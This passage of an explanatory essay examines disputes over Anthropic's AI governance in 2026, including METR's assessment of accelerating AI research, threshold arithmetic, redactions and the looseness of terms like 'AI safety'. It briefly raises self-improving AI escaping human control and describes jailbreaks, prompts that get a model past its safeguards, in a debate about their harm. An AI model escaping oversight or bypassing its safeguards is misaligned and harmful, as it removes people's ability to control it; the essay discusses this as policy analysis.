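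These two findings are compatible, because a warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the danger arises. The hospital might suspend its assistant when clinicians miss 31 of 300 planted errors, even though no patient has come to harm.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The filing does not contradict Anthropic's August statement, which was about the speed-up so far, but it also does not show that the August statement fairly summarized what the company knew.

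### What "twice as fast" means

METR also studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the limit to well-specified tasks.

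METR's comparison also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. Imagine that a company's models gained 8 points a year on some index during METR's baseline period, and 10 points a year during the fastest sustained stretch before AI helped much. They now gain 16. By METR's comparison, progress has sped up by

16 / 8 = 2

but by the policy's comparison it has sped up by only

16 / 10 = 1.6

One person could then say that progress had doubled and another that the company was still below its threshold, and both would be correct. METR itself warned that a slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

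Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra shows how this could fit with a doubling of overall progress. Models improve through extra computing power as well as better methods, so better methods would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments stays the same, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast, and faster still as the easy discoveries run out. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, but it depends on a very simple model, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

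### Which of the claims can be true together

| Claim | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause | Governance | The old and new versions of its policy |
| Catastrophic risk from its July models was low | Safety | Tests of the models and evidence about their use |
| Its August report understated the speed-up | Assurance | The public and private versions, side by side |
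| It has met its threshold for accelerated progress | A forecast, judged against a governance rule | The forecast and the wording of the rule |
| It is wrong to race to build self-improving AI | A value judgement about governance | No document or test by itself |

All five claims could be true. A company with low-risk models can weaken its promises, publish a misleading summary and then correctly announce that it has met its own threshold. It can also pause without having promised to, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run later that month.

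Comparisons with other companies add to the confusion. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in its summer safety index, but not to Anthropic. Its chair, Max Tegmark, and president, Anthony Aguirre, both signed the statement. Their signatures are consistent with the grades, because a company can do better than its rivals and still not meet a given definition of "safe".

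The critics' strongest case is about governance. Anthropic says that self-improving AI could escape human control, and METR's findings suggest that AI is already speeding up the company's research substantially. If the warning is right, Anthropic is taking a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it, and their main protection is a policy that the company can rewrite. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous one. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not done so.

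Anthropic has long replied that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Its best evidence is its openness to METR, which described the access it received as "unprecedented". Anthropic let METR publish unwelcome conclusions, and it announced, based on a forecast, that it had met its threshold when it could have waited for firmer observations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits the company for allowing the investigation.

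That openness had limits, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR also did not try the unreleased models, so its assessment was about the pace of research and could not show whether those models were safe. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto its publication but redacted nothing. The evaluators saw much more in the later assessment, but the public could check much less of what they had seen.

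The critics are right that Anthropic weakened an important commitment, and METR has shown that the company's public reports deserve careful checking. Neither point establishes that its current models are unsafe. Whether the company should be trying to build self-improving AI at all depends on two things METR was not assessing: what Anthropic's rivals would do if it stopped, and how much risk a private company may impose on everyone else.

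### The case for loose terms

Loose terms can be useful in politics. The signatories of the statement include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US. Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's executive director, as saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Verdon probably wouldn't have signed a demand that Anthropic pause its research, and people who fear that rivals would copy Anthropic's methods might not have signed a demand that it publish them. They could all agree on "not a safe AI company", and a statement with so many unlikely allies gets more attention than a precise one with few signatures.

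The phrase becomes a problem when somebody has to act on it. Anthropic could not tell from the statement what it would have to do to become a safe AI company, and the signatories would probably give it contradictory answers.

A coalition can also get a law passed that omits part of what it wanted. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" rules and assume that these will cover attacks. The officials who draft the rules separate safety from security, as their predecessors did for other technologies, and cover only accidents. The loose term helped to get the law passed, but nobody noticed in time that the rules left out attacks. A coalition can reasonably use a broad slogan to get a subject onto the agenda, as long as it defines its terms before anyone drafts the rules.

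Another defence of loose terms is that arguments about words are often arguments about values, so better definitions will not end them. This is true of the dispute over the American institute's scope. Everyone on the panel could have accepted one definition of "AI safety" and still disagreed about whether a small institute should spend its money on the risks from biased hiring software or from biological weapons. But that argument would have been more useful, because they could have compared the harms and the costs.

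Other disputes would mostly disappear if each side said what it was assessing. Qi and colleagues describe one about "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Critics of this research say that the bomb-making instructions from a jailbroken model are too naive to be dangerous. Security researchers reply that the safeguard has failed, and that a later model with the same weakness might give better instructions. The critics are assessing the current harm, while the researchers are assessing how well the safeguard works. If both sides made this clear, their remaining disagreement would mostly be about how urgently to fix the weakness.

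Clearer terms would not resolve the dispute over Anthropic's redactions. Both sides can agree that hiding the evidence weakens assurance, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. If he is right, publishing them would give the public better assurance but might make the world less safe. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to the company's rivals, though lawmakers would then have to decide what pace is too fast.
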